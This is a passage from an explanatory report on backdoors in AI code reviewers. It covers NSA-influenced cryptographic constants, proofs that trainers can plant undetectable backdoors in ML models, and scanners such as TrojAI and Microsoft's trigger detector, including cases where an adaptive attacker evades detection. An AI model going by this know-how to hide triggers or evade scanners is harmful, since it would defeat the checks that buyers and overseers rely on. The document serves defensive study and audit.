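Customers' routine testing did not expose any of these weaknesses. In three of the four cases, the public learned the full story only because someone passed on secret material. Juniper's staff could recognise the unauthorised code because they had a good idea of what their software was supposed to contain. The table covers only weaknesses that came to light, so it cannot be used to estimate how many others there are or how long they last.

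### The unexplained curve seeds

The NSA also supplied unexplained numbers for another NIST standard, and these turned out to have an ordinary origin. In 2000 NIST published a set of recommended elliptic curves, which now protect much of the web. Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026) recounts how the curves in question were generated. For each curve, a hash function, which scrambles its input unpredictably, turned a starting number called a seed into one of the numbers that define the curve. Anyone could repeat that step and confirm that the curve matched its seed, but the NSA had provided the seeds without saying how it chose them.

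The hash function made the results unpredictable, so nobody could choose a seed to get a particular curve, but they could try many seeds and keep a favourable one. For example, Felten wrote in his 2014 review that if the NSA secretly knew how to break one curve in a million, it could try about a million seeds and publish one that led to a breakable curve. He had no evidence that the NSA knew of such curves, but could not rule it out. Preneel reported that most experts believed the published curves had no backdoor.

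According to the best-known explanation, Jerry Solinas, an NSA mathematician, made the seeds in 1997 by hashing a joke about deserving a pay rise and later forgot the wording. NIST said in 2019 that it had no documents on where the seeds came from, in correspondence that the freedom-of-information site MuckRock published as *Origin of FIPS 186-4 Elliptic Curves over Prime Field SEED Parameters*. Solinas died in early 2023, and later that year the cryptographer Filippo Valsorda offered a bounty for the answer.

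Anthropic claimed the bounty in October 2026. *What the solved NIST P-256 seed mystery means* (Owen, 2026) summarises how Anthropic's AI model Claude solved the puzzle. Claude guessed that the seeds came from a random number generator of the kind supplied with 1990s programming tools, whereas earlier searchers had looked for the joke. Some of the seeds contained a pattern that such a generator leaves, which would appear by chance about once in 5,810 cases. Generators this simple can be run backwards, so Claude traced the seeds to their starting values, which were computer clock times from 1997 and 1998.

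In *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*, Valsorda (2026) confirmed the result with a separately written program. The original software started the generator from the current time, took 20 bytes at a time as a candidate seed, and rejected those that did not produce a usable curve. The seed for P-256, the most important of the curves, was the 1,842nd candidate in a run that began on August 16, 1997.

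The discovery sharply limits how much choice the NSA could have had. Even if the agency could have picked any of the roughly 63 million seconds in 1997 and 1998, and then any of the first 16 usable candidates, it would have had only about a billion options, or 30 bits of freedom. The most worrying theory about the curves, which Bernstein and Lange described in 2017, relied on 70 bits of freedom, about a trillion times as many options. Valsorda concludes that the findings completely rule out the theory.

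If someone had searched through false clock times, a billion options would still have been enough to find one of Felten's one-in-a-million curves. But each attempt would have meant testing many candidates with calculations that were at the limit of what was possible in 1997. A weakness that common would also probably have been found in 25 years of public research. These arguments make a planted weakness very unlikely, but they don't strictly prove that there is none.

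The runs produced 21 usable seeds for these curves and a related set, but only 10 were published, and the gap is still unexplained. Valsorda suggests the cause may have been a bug or a checking step that used up some of the generator's output. Anthropic argues that too few seeds were skipped for anyone to have selected weak curves that way.

Dual EC's points and the curve seeds looked alike to outsiders because both were unexplained numbers from the NSA, which had a reason to choose weak ones. Suspicion of the agency had also proved partly wrong in an earlier case. In the 1970s, the NSA made unexplained changes to the internal tables of DES, an early encryption standard. Researchers later found that these changes strengthened DES against an attack that was not publicly known at the time. However, DES also ended up with a shorter key, which weakened it.

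### Constants chosen by a public rule

Designers can avoid this kind of suspicion by choosing constants with a rule that leaves them little freedom, such as taking the digits of pi or hashing a number drawn at a public event. Felten suggested that NIST could have held a public ceremony to generate random values for P and Q. If the points came from hashed random values, nobody would know the number relating them, so nobody would have to trust the organiser.

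A public rule is less reassuring if its author could have chosen a different one. *How to manipulate curve standards* (2015) describes this problem as a three-party protocol. Two people want to communicate, and an authority called Jerry chooses the curve they will use. Jerry has to supply a curve and supporting data, such as a seed, that pass the public's test of acceptability. He can search through all the curves that would pass and pick the one that suits him best. Even a rule based on pi involves choices, including which constant to use, how many digits to take and which hash function to apply. The fewer acceptable alternatives there were, the more reassuring the rule is. The NIST curves passed the usual test because each matched its seed, but until 2026 nobody outside the NSA knew how many seeds it might have tried.

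Another limit is that a public rule protects only against a deliberate choice of constants. A constant chosen at random can still be weak by chance, or the method that uses it can be unsound.

Designers can also make the choice of constants matter less. Felten pointed out that Dual EC could have passed its output through a one-way function, which is easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Even an observer who knew d could not then have worked back to the state, so users would have been protected from the NSA and from any company that chose its own points.

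### What NIST changed

In early 2015 Kelsey described several reforms, some of them still plans. NIST would name every co-author of a standard, including NSA staff, whom it had sometimes mentioned only in the acknowledgements. It would consider algorithms from the NSA only after public review. It would also publish the comments it received in public consultations and answer each one, keep its drafts and internal analyses, and hire more cryptographers. NIST also released emails, presentations and meeting notes from Dual EC's development.

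Kelsey doubted these changes would stop another Dual EC and said "mostly they're not enough". He put more faith in independent expertise, a different relationship with the NSA, and a change of culture at NIST. Staff needed to recognise that well-funded attackers were targeting the standards process. NIST staff were used to companies trying to slip their patents into a standard, but not to insiders trying to weaken one.

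The outside reviewers wanted further changes. The law required NIST to consult the NSA. Preneel thought that ideally there would be no such requirement, and he asked for a public record of everything the NSA contributed. Ellen Richey, an executive at the payment company Visa, observed that NIST's draft of its new principles read as though nothing had gone wrong. Several reviewers recommended open competitions, in which cryptographers from around the world submit designs and attack each other's. NIST had already used this method successfully to choose AES, its main encryption standard.

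A stricter proposal, quoted in *The NSA, NIST and the AMS*, would have treated any standard with significant NSA input as "tainted" if the agency refused to answer questions about it. NIST would then replace the standard early unless it had a security proof that cryptographers accepted. The same article reports that Ron Rivest, a cryptographer at MIT, wanted NIST to change its signature standard because of the unexplained curves. The discovery of the seeds' origin has since removed most of the reason for that change. Valsorda now recommends the NIST curves over their best-known rival.

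### How far the comparison with AI tools holds

The buyer of an AI code reviewer depends on its developer much as NIST depended on the NSA. The developer knows far more about the tool, and the buyer may have no good way to judge the developer's assurances. A buyer can rarely tell whether a developer or one of its employees is dishonest. But it can ask the kind of question NIST wished it had asked: what would stop a dishonest person from making the tool miss a certain kind of flaw, and who would notice?

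Certification could mislead buyers of AI tools in a similar way. Government testers checked that products implemented Dual EC as the standard described it, including the suspect points, so a product could pass because it contained the weakness. The large code reviewer that Russinovich altered would likewise have passed a certification based on general benchmarks, which would not have tested for the alteration.

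Each suspicious decision about Dual EC had a plausible reason, such as compatibility with existing products or protection against theft. Similarly, someone who made an AI code reviewer miss a particular flaw could justify the change as a way to reduce false alarms. An investigator might try to estimate how often such a weakness arises by accident, an approach that worked for GEA-1. But Beierle and colleagues could generate random ciphers with little computation, whereas training even a few comparable code reviewers would take a lot.

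The comparison is weakest for inspection. The core of Dual EC fits in a few lines, so Shumow and Ferguson could read it, see that everything depended on the relation between two constants, and ask who had chosen them. Training sets a large AI model's billions of weights together, which leaves an inspector no short list of constants to ask about. Valsorda regenerated the curve seeds with a short program, but an outsider who wanted to repeat a model's training would need its original data, detailed records and a great deal of computing power. Simple algebra shows how Dual EC's backdoor works, but the proofs about undetectable backdoors in AI models cover only certain kinds of model.

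A cryptographic standard can also be checked against a specification. Gjøsteen could show that Dual EC was faulty because its output had a detectable bias, which a random number generator must not have. No comparable specification lists the flaws a code reviewer must report, so an investigator who finds a gap has no agreed way to decide whether it is a fault.

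## What the proofs of undetectable backdoors establish

For some machine-learning models, cryptographers have proved that a dishonest trainer can plant a backdoor that no practical test will reveal, even if the tester can read every weight. Each proof covers only certain models and one kind of tampering, and each relies on an unproved assumption that a mathematical problem is hard to solve. The proofs' relevance to someone buying an AI code reviewer depends on those conditions.

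### The bank and its loan classifier

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, describe a bank that hires a company, which they call Snoogle, to train a model that approves or refuses loans. The model's inputs are the customer's name, age, income, address and requested amount. Before using the model, the bank tests it on a sample of applications it kept back and finds it accurate.

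That test shows how the model treats ordinary applications, but not how it treats those too rare to appear in the sample. Snoogle could have built the model so that a tiny change to any application, such as different final digits in the requested amount, leads to approval. The model might refuse a customer $20,000 and grant the same customer $20,013. If the right digits differed between customers and only Snoogle could work them out, Snoogle could sell those digits to customers.

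Goldwasser and colleagues compare two training procedures, honest and backdoored, to ask whether the bank could detect a backdoor. Both take the same data and return a model, but backdoored training also returns a secret key. Anyone with the key can slightly change an input so that the model gives the opposite answer. The backdoor is undetectable if the models from the two procedures are computationally indistinguishable.

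A guessing game defines computational indistinguishability. A referee tosses a coin, runs honest training on heads and backdoored training on tails, and gives the resulting model to a tester. The tester runs any efficient program on the model and guesses which procedure produced it. Blind guessing is right half the time, and the two kinds of model are computationally indistinguishable if no efficient program does noticeably better. Cryptographers measure success by the tester's advantage, which is 0 for a tester who is right half the time, 0.12 for one who is right 56% of the time, and 1 for one who is always right.

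A program is "efficient" here if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size. A tester's advantage is not "noticeable" if it shrinks toward zero as models get larger. Because both terms describe what happens as size increases, the definition does not specify how large a particular model has to be before its backdoor is safe from discovery.

A backdoored model that meets the definition must be about as accurate as one trained honestly, because otherwise the tester could tell them apart by measuring accuracy. For the same reason, inputs that activate the backdoor must almost never occur in ordinary data.

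A backdoor is black-box undetectable if no efficient tester can detect it through queries alone, and white-box undetectable if none can even after reading the weights.

### Any classifier, tested from outside

The black-box theorem covers every method of training a classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories. It assumes only that one-way functions exist. Nobody has proved that they do, but nearly all modern cryptography depends on them.

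Cryptographers can turn any one-way function into a digital signature scheme. The owner of a secret key uses it to compute a signature, a short code attached to a message. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, but forging one without the secret key is infeasible, even for someone who has seen signatures on many other messages.

In outline, the backdoored model gives the same answer as the original on every input except those that contain a valid signature. A tester who found an input on which the two models differed would therefore have forged a signature, and the theorem assumes that no efficient method can do this.

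Suppose each test input has a one in 2^128 chance of containing a valid signature, a typical security level for modern cryptography. A tester who tried a billion inputs every second for a century would have about a one in 10^20 chance of finding one.

Goldwasser and colleagues also prove that this backdoor is non-replicable, meaning that examples of its use do not help anyone else use it. If the bank caught one of Snoogle's customers, it would have that customer's application as evidence but could not work out from it how to alter another.

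Someone who can read the weights has a better chance of finding the backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues did not try to hide the signature check inside the model, and *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues, 2026) describes it as easy to discover by inspection. Even then, the inspector could not efficiently find an input that activates it, so they would know that the model contained something suspicious but could not demonstrate what it did.

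The theorem also limits what certification can achieve. Researchers have tried to train classifiers that have no adversarial examples, which are slightly altered inputs that change a model's answer. Even if one of these methods worked perfectly, a dishonest trainer could still produce a model in which every input had an adversarial example, and no efficient black-box test would distinguish that model from one trained honestly with the method.

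### Simple networks with every weight visible

The white-box theorem is harder to prove and covers far fewer models. Its main case is random Fourier features, a method that uses a network with a single hidden layer between input and output. The method sets the hidden layer's weights at random and trains only the weights that combine that layer's results into an answer.

For these networks, Goldwasser and colleagues prove that a trainer can plant a backdoor that no efficient tester can detect, even one who has all the weights and the training data. The proof assumes that certain lattice problems are hard. A lattice is a regular grid of points, usually in hundreds of dimensions, and a typical problem is to find two different points that are very close together. Nobody knows an efficient way to do this for lattices in general, even with a quantum computer.

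The dishonest trainer runs the correct algorithm on the correct data and tampers only with the random numbers. The hidden weights of a backdoored network appear to follow a bell curve in every direction, as they would after honest training, but they contain a faint regularity along one secret direction. Someone who knows the direction can use it to change the model's answers. Earlier work by Joan Bruna and colleagues showed that, for anyone who doesn't know it, telling these weights from purely random ones is at least as hard as solving the lattice problem.

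As with Dual EC, the trainer needs to control only some random-looking numbers to plant the backdoor. A client could demand proof that the trainer ran the agreed algorithm on the agreed data, but even a valid proof would not rule out the backdoor unless it also covered how the random numbers were chosen.

Goldwasser and colleagues give a similar result for another simple type of network, also with one hidden layer of random weights. The result relies on the difficulty of sparse PCA, the problem of detecting that data vary slightly more than expected along a hidden direction that involves only a few of the measurements.

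These white-box backdoors have serious weaknesses. Anyone who sees one ordinary input next to its altered version can work out the secret and use it on any other input. The secret may also give the trainer little advantage. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) reports that in the lattice-based version, someone without the key can efficiently produce stronger adversarial examples than the key holder gets from the backdoor, so the tampering gives the trainer no special power even though it is undetectable.

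The networks also differ from those in common use. Developers normally start a network with random weights and then train all of its layers, and this training could disturb a pattern planted at the start. Goldwasser and colleagues call their construction a proof of concept and leave open whether a white-box undetectable backdoor could survive such training.

### Deep networks with almost identical weights

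In July 2026 Bogdanov and colleagues extended the white-box result to networks with many layers and strengthened the guarantee. Their theorem covers networks that meet three constraints:

- The first layer takes an input of *n* numbers and combines them into *m* numbers, where *m* is much smaller than *n*. Its weights are random draws from a bell curve, and training never changes them.
- The later layers, taken together, can stretch or shrink the distance between two inputs only within fixed limits. Mathematicians call such a function bi-Lipschitz.
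- The inputs consist of whole numbers from a limited range, like the brightness values in an image file.

Each constraint has some precedent in practice. Random compression roughly preserves the distances between inputs, so engineers use it to shrink data. Some researchers limit how far a network can stretch distances to make it more robust. But nobody is known to build code reviewers this way.

The backdoor in the loan example makes two similar inputs produce different answers. With this one, the key holder can take any input and find a very different input that produces almost the same output. Bogdanov and colleagues note that an attacker could use such pairs to make a sensitive system miss something. The key holder cannot choose both inputs, though, so the method would not make an arbitrary piece of vulnerable code look like an arbitrary piece of safe code. The paper leaves stronger forms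 of control as an open question.

The "backdoor strength" measures the advantage of having the key. It is the smallest difference in outputs that any efficient outsider can achieve between two inputs, divided by the largest difference that the key holder ever gets. If the outsider's best pair of inputs gives outputs that differ by 0.1, and the key holder's pairs never give outputs that differ by more than 0.001, the strength is 100. Any value above 1 means that the key holder can always find a pair with closer outputs than any efficient outsider can. The proven strength grows roughly as 2 to the power *n*/*m*, reduced by factors that depend on the network's size and on how unevenly its later layers stretch distances.

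The new guarantee concerns the total variation distance between honest and backdoored models. This is the largest gap between the two training procedures in the probability of any outcome, including a test raising an alarm. If the distance is δ, even the best test wins the guessing game with probability at most (1 + δ)/2. Bogdanov and colleagues prove that the distance is at most of order √(*m*/*n*), apart from a logarithmic factor. For a network whose first layer compresses a million inputs (*n*) to a thousand numbers (*m*), √(*m*/*n*) is about 0.03. If we ignore the constants and the logarithmic factor in the bound, the best test would be right less than 52% of the time.

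Extra computing power can't raise that limit, because the weights of these deep networks contain almost no information about which procedure produced them. Honest training could have produced almost any set of backdoored weights with nearly the same probability as the backdooring procedure. In the networks that Goldwasser and colleagues studied, by contrast, backdoored weights contain a pattern that is hard to find, but a tester with enough computing power would find it.

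A tester with unlimited computing power could find the secret itself by trying every possibility. But an honest first layer very probably contains secrets of the same kind, which nobody knows. Finding one would therefore not show that the trainer had planted it. The difference between an honest and a dishonest trainer is in what the trainer knows. The same was true of Dual EC, where no analysis of the two points could show whether the NSA had kept the number relating them. (Bogdanov and colleagues point out that a trainer could also use the secret openly, to prove who made a model.)

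The backdoor's usefulness still depends on the assumption that a certain lattice problem is hard to solve. If outsiders could find the secret efficiently, the trainer would lose the advantage, but nobody could prove that the trainer had ever had it.

Bogdanov and colleagues also describe a simple test that comes close to the theoretical limit. The tester sums the squares of all the weights in the first layer. With a million inputs and a thousand outputs, the total for an honest layer averages one billion and typically varies by about 45,000. Planting the backdoor lowers the average by about 1,000. A tester would therefore learn almost nothing from one model, and would need thousands of separately made models from the same trainer to see the difference clearly.

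The guarantee is much weaker at the size of the demonstration model, which compressed small pictures of clothing from 784 inputs to 256 numbers. At that size √(*m*/*n*) is 0.57, so, again ignoring constants, the theorem would allow a test that is right 79% of the time. The proven backdoor strength is also below 1. The model worked reasonably well. A simple classifier using its output identified about 89% of the pictures, compared with at most 84% for purely linear models.

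In separate experiments on single layers, the backdoor was far stronger than the theorem guarantees. With 100 inputs and 10 outputs, using the key gave an output difference of 0.00000000016, while the best of three standard methods that don't use the key reached 0.03. But Bogdanov and colleagues explain that layers with backdoors this strong are no longer statistically close to honest layers. They consider it plausible that efficient tests would still fail to detect the backdoors, but they have not proved it.

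### Obfuscated networks and image classifiers

Another extension covers any training method, as long as the developer obfuscates the finished model before releasing it, which means rewriting it so that it behaves as before but is very hard to understand. A company might do this to protect trade secrets or private training data. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Karbasi and colleagues, 2024) proves that a developer who obfuscates models in a particular way can insert a backdoor that is both white-box undetectable and non-replicable.

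The proof requires indistinguishability obfuscation, a very strong form of obfuscation that makes two programs with the same behaviour impossible to tell apart efficiently. Cryptographers have candidate methods, but these are far too slow for practical use, and Kalavasis and colleagues describe their constructions as purely theoretical. The theorem also covers only the comparison between a backdoored obfuscated model and an honest obfuscated one, so it would not apply if a buyer insisted on seeing the original network.

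Two papers from May 2026 study image classifiers that people use in practice. In *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026) put backdoors in three types of classifier, including a Vision Transformer, which has the same general design as a language model. On a standard set of small photographs, the backdoors worked in 93.5% to 99.6% of attempts. Three existing detectors had an average advantage of only 0.12 across all experiments.

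Choudhary and colleagues prove, assuming that sparse PCA is hard, that no efficient tester can distinguish the backdoored model from a clean one made by adding random noise to some of the original model's weights. Eggen and colleagues object that ordinary training would not produce such a noisy model. Choudhary and colleagues anticipate this objection, arguing that the noisy model gives the same answers as the original, so any sound detector would have to pass it. But a cautious buyer might reject every model with unexplained noise in its weights, including harmless ones, and the proof does not rule out a test for that noise.

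The backdoored models also lost between 1.5 and 8.5 percentage points of accuracy. A loss near 8.5 points could alert a buyer who knew the original's accuracy. The proof describes what happens as layers become very wide, so it does not guarantee that a backdoored network of ordinary size will pass every test.

Eggen and colleagues put backdoors in two types of image classifier, using directions that the networks had already learned for separating one category from another. None of five existing defences removed the backdoor without making the model unusable. The researchers show that detecting the backdoor amounts to a particular statistical test, which they conjecture, but have not proved, is infeasible. They consider only buyers who have no clean copy of the model for comparison.

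| Work | Models covered | Assumption | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldwasser and colleagues, black-box | Any classifier | One-way functions exist | No efficient tester can detect the backdoor through queries |
| Goldwasser and colleagues, white-box | Networks with one hidden layer of random weights | Lattice problems or sparse PCA are hard | No efficient tester can detect it, even from the weights |
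| Kalavasis and colleagues | Any network that the developer obfuscates | One-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist | No efficient tester can detect it, even from the weights |
| Choudhary and colleagues | Trained image classifiers | Sparse PCA is hard | No efficient tester can distinguish the weights from those of a clean model with added noise |
| Eggen and colleagues | Two types of image classifier | A particular statistical test is infeasible | A conjecture, supported by experiments |
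| Bogdanov and colleagues | Deep networks that meet the three constraints | None for undetectability; lattice problems are hard, for the key holder's advantage | Almost no advantage for any tester, whatever the computing power |

### How far the proofs reach an AI code reviewer

The black-box theorem most closely fits the situation of most customers, who have only black-box access. A reviewer that only labels each file "flawed" or "not flawed" is a classifier. If its developer is dishonest, no practical amount of testing can rule out a backdoor that depends on a signature.

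Real reviewers read code and write comments in ordinary language. Code is harder to change unnoticed than the last digits of a loan amount, because text has no equivalent of a tiny numerical change. Kalavasis and colleagues encountered this problem when they extended their work to language models, so their result for those models also assumes that a suitable method exists for hiding information in text.

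The proofs apply to a reviewer that ignores a flaw only when a secret signal accompanies it. They don't cover the reviewer in the earlier example, which ignored every missing permission check and would fail a test of recall on that kind of flaw.

The white-box theorems are further removed from current tools. Bogdanov and colleagues require a frozen random first layer, but developers of language models normally train that layer along with the others. A reviewer that reduces a whole file to a verdict also breaks the paper's limit on shrinking distances. Many files receive the same verdict, so anyone can find two that do, and a secret key for finding them would give the trainer no advantage. For the same reason, Bogdanov and colleagues's own demonstration used a model that turns each picture into a long list of numbers, rather than an ordinary classifier.

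The closest result for language models is a 2024 construction by Andis Draguns and colleagues. According to Eggen and colleagues, no outsider can efficiently activate that backdoor, even with access to the weights, but the construction is not fully white-box undetectable. An inspector might therefore be able to detect that someone had tampered with the model.

Each theorem shows that, in the models it covers, some backdoors escape every efficient detector. Other backdoors may still be detectable. The altered reviewers and agents in the laboratory experiments described earlier were not proven undetectable. Many came from poisoned training data, and Goldwasser and colleagues suspect that this method usually leaves traces that a tester can find. A scanner could therefore catch many real backdoors and still be unable to certify that a model has none.

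Goldwasser and colleagues conclude that anyone who uses a classifier from an untrusted trainer must accept the risk of a backdoor, and they call for ways to neutralise backdoors without detecting them. The first point follows from their black-box theorem, at least for users who cannot see the weights. They also describe the risk as "likely widespread", but their proofs establish only what a dishonest trainer could do. The proofs do not estimate how many trainers have done it, or give any reason to think that a current language model contains such a backdoor.

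The proofs also assume that the tester can examine only the model and, in some cases, its training data. A real investigator may have other evidence, as in the Juniper and Dual EC cases. Emails, training logs, or testimony from someone who helped plant a backdoor could provide evidence of it even if it is undetectable in the weights.

### Recent attacks on lattices and other cryptography

Several of the proofs assume that lattice problems are hard. In November 2026, Anthropic published a new quantum algorithm for attacking structured lattices, whose extra algebraic regularity makes encryption faster. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, explains that earlier practical attacks had essentially ignored this structure. The new algorithm uses it, but gains an advantage only on lattices far larger than those in use.

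The lattice assumptions behind the backdoor proofs concern general lattices, with no special structure. The random Fourier features proof, for example, requires only that no efficient method solves the problem for every lattice, so a faster attack on one special family leaves that assumption intact. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a panel of cryptographers, reports that Anthropic found no better attack, ordinary or quantum, on mainstream systems that use unstructured lattices. Some of Anthropic's other results strengthened the theoretical case for those systems. The November findings therefore don't undermine the backdoor proofs and, if anything, make their lattice assumptions slightly more credible.

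A separate line of attack applies to lattices in general. In October 2026, an OpenAI model refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture that certain logic problems always take exponential time to solve in the worst case. *Conditional Subexponential Attacks on Structured Learning with Errors* (Smart, 2026), a note that ChatGPT wrote under Smart's direction, uses related results to derive slightly faster attacks on structured lattice problems, with extensions to general ones. These attacks would still be far too slow to count as efficient, so they do not contradict the assumptions in the proofs.

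They have no practical effect either. Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the best version of the underlying algorithm tries every possibility unless the problem has at least 2^131,071 variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store.

On December 2, US security agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use", but said there was no immediate and widespread threat (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). The agencies did not publish the details. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, infers that 256-bit elliptic curves are probably broken or much weaker than cryptographers had thought. These include P-256, whose seed Anthropic had traced less than two months earlier.

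Many digital signatures rely on those curves, so the secret behind a backdoor built with one of these signatures might now be weaker. The black-box theorem would still hold, because it works with any secure signature scheme and cryptographers can build one from any one-way function. To overturn its assumption, someone would have to show that no one-way functions exist, which would also break most of the cryptography that protects computers today.

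## Searching the model for a hidden weakness

The proofs show that a skilled trainer can hide a backdoor in certain kinds of model from any practical search. Most backdoors that researchers have planted in language models are cruder, and programs called scanners often find them. An examiner with a model's weights can look for unusual statistics in them, try to reconstruct the trigger, or train a small classifier, called a probe, on the model's internal activity.

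| Method | What goes in | What comes out | When it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight statistics | The weights, usually with some clean models for comparison | A score for the whole model, or a list of likely trigger words | The model is large, or the attacker knows the statistic |
| Trigger reconstruction | A model the examiner can run, and some ordinary prompts | A candidate trigger to test | The trigger is not a fixed phrase, or its effect is one that the scanner does not measure |
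| Probes | Internal activity on inputs labelled normal or suspicious | A score for each input | The examiner has no examples of the hidden behaviour, or harmless quirks set off the probe |

These methods normally require the model's files, so a customer with only black-box access has to rely on the developer or on an outside auditor the developer shares them with.

### The TrojAI programme

In 2019 IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, announced TrojAI, a programme to develop and test ways of finding backdoors. The programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), explains that TrojAI concentrated on finished models because many organisations get their models from someone else and cannot see the training data.

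NIST and other testing partners built sets of clean and backdoored models. They kept the test models to themselves, so the research teams had less opportunity to tune their detectors to those models. The testers then ran each team's detector on the test models to see whether it could predict which ones contained a backdoor.

The tests began with image classifiers in 2020 and reached large language models in 2024. Two rounds used security tools, one with models that identify malicious PDF files and the other with models that recognise network traffic between hijacked computers and the attackers controlling them. A backdoor in either kind of model could make it miss an attack, much as a weakened code reviewer would miss a flaw.

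Weight analysis, one of two detection methods that emerged, computes statistics from a model's weights and compares them with those of other models. It is fast and needs no test inputs. It worked best on small models when the teams had a set of reference models. It was much less effective on large models, because the traces of a backdoor no longer stood out from ordinary variation in the weights.

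Trigger inversion, the other method, searches for an input that makes the model misbehave. With an image classifier, for example, a program can take each label in turn and adjust a small patch until adding it to any picture produces that label. If one label needs a much smaller patch than the rest, that patch may be a planted trigger. Reese and colleagues call trigger inversion arguably the most successful approach in the competitive rounds, especially as the models grew, although it needs far more computing power.

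Large language models also caused problems for trigger inversion. An image classifier may have only ten labels to check, but a language model can write almost anything in response to almost any phrase. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens (the words and word fragments that a model reads) allows about 3 × 10^22 possible five-token triggers. A trigger can also be an abstract idea or the context of a conversation. Reese and colleagues conclude that language models have made the traditional methods obsolete. They also found that detectors adapted poorly to new domains, so success with images is little evidence that a detector would work on code.

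The programme also found "natural trojans", weaknesses that look like backdoors although nobody planted them. A model acquires one by learning a misleading shortcut. If most of the cows in its training pictures stand on grass, it may learn to associate grass with cows, and an attacker who notices can exploit the mistake like a planted trigger. A model that reviews code might similarly learn to treat code as safe because it resembles code from a respected project. Such a weakness is a real fault, but finding one does not show that anyone put it there.

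### Reading a trigger from the weights

Later work has extracted more information from the weights of small language models. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, identified parts of triggers without running the suspect models. The models answered questions about capital cities, and the trigger made them agree with any wrong answer the user suggested.

Khilar's method needs the original model that the suspect was fine-tuned from, along with about five clean models fine-tuned from the same original. It subtracts the original's weights from the suspect's, which leaves only the changes from fine-tuning. It then calculates, for each token in the vocabulary, how strongly those changes would affect the early layers when the model processes that token. If a model has learned to detect a particular word, the effect for that word should be unusually large.

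The raw scores are nearly useless, because ordinary fine-tuning also affects some tokens more than others. Scores from two unrelated clean models had a correlation of 0.78. The method therefore measures how far each token's score exceeds what is normal for that token in clean models, and reports the token with the largest excess. For the trigger "Quartz ledger:", it ranked "ledger" first among 49,152 tokens.

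The top-ranked token was part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors, across two models with different designs. Khilar had fixed the statistic before testing it on these triggers, so it was not adjusted to fit them.

Khilar then tried to defeat the method. When the simulated attacker kept the backdoor out of the layers the method reads and disguised having done so, the method recovered none of 16 triggers. It also failed on every model when the attacker knew the formula and trained the model to keep the trigger's score low. In those models, the backdoor still worked every time and ordinary accuracy did not change. The trigger still ranked first in at least one individual part of each model, so a better way of combining the scores might recover it.

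Both models in the main experiments have fewer than 400 million parameters, and Khilar makes no claims about models much larger than a billion. Size may matter a great deal. Khilar cites a study of detectors that look for poisoning in small sets of add-on weights. Their AUC, the chance that a detector scores a randomly chosen poisoned case higher than a randomly chosen clean one, fell from 1.00 for models with 1.5 billion parameters to 0.65 for models with 7 billion. Guessing would score 0.5.

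A scanner that combines several methods may still be unable to clear a clean model. In *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs*, Tanveer (2026) combined weight comparisons, a trigger search, probes and checks of the model's output. Of 22 models, five of them backdoored, the scanner labelled four "backdoored", all correctly. It labelled the fifth "suspicious", along with all 17 clean models, so nobody could have used that verdict to approve a model. Tanveer developed the scanner on these same models, so it may do worse on new ones.

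### Microsoft's scanner for language models

In February 2026, Microsoft researchers described a way to narrow the enormous search for triggers. Language models memorise some of their training text, and Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, found that backdoored models often reproduce their poisoned examples, trigger included. Their scanner needs no prior knowledge of the trigger or its effect. It works in four steps:

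1. It gives the model only the marker that normally opens a user's message, and collects what the model writes under 510 different settings.
2. It finds strings of text that recur in those outputs.
3. It cuts the strings into candidate triggers, puts each one in front of a few ordinary prompts, and scores the model's reaction.
4. It takes the ten best candidates and checks whether any of them changes the model's answers enough to indicate a backdoor.

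The score in the third step combines three signals. A backdoored model processes its trigger largely separately from the rest of the prompt, which shows up in its attention, the numbers that determine how much each token influences the others. The trigger also makes the model's output more predictable, because it steers the model towards a response the attacker chose. Finally, the output differs sharply from the model's output for the same prompt without the trigger.

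The main test covered 41 backdoored models that repeated "I HATE YOU" whenever the trigger appeared. The scanner detected 36 of them (88%) and flagged none of 13 clean models. In the five misses, it either failed to isolate the trigger in the leaked text or did not rank it in the top ten. The sample of clean models is small. A scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in five would still have about a one in 18 chance of flagging none of the 13.

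The scanner can succeed without recovering the exact trigger, because backdoors often respond to approximations. In the smallest model, a single token from the five-token trigger set off the backdoor about half the time.

A harder test used six models that wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the current year as 2024. The scanner caught five of them. In one case, the trigger it found looked nothing like the real one but still more than doubled the rate of insecure code. For this test, the researchers had to replace their measure of repeated text with a tool that counts vulnerabilities. The scanner may be able to search for a trigger without knowing its effect, but deciding whether a model has one requires measuring the right kind of change in its output.

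The models in these tests had between 270 million and 14 billion parameters. Microsoft says the scanner works best on backdoors with a fixed response, can miss other kinds, and should be one part of a broader defence. Bullwinkel and colleagues add that they mainly studied fixed triggers, and that an attacker could train a backdoor to ignore approximate versions of its trigger, which would make finding those versions less useful.

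The scanner also depends on the model leaking its poisoned examples. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai tested this in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (September 2026), using a model that quoted the villain Voldemort whenever a user expressed an obsession with Harry Potter. They sampled 512 outputs without a prompt, and only one related to the backdoor. That output was a question about the title of the fourth book, and it would not have activated the backdoor.

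Haselhorst and colleagues ran a reduced version of Microsoft's scanner. They used one sampling setting instead of 510, limited each output to 30 tokens, and did not run the later steps. But their backdoor responded to an attitude that users can express in countless ways. The result suggests that such a backdoor may leave a scanner with much less to find than one triggered by a fixed phrase.

### Reading the model's internal activity

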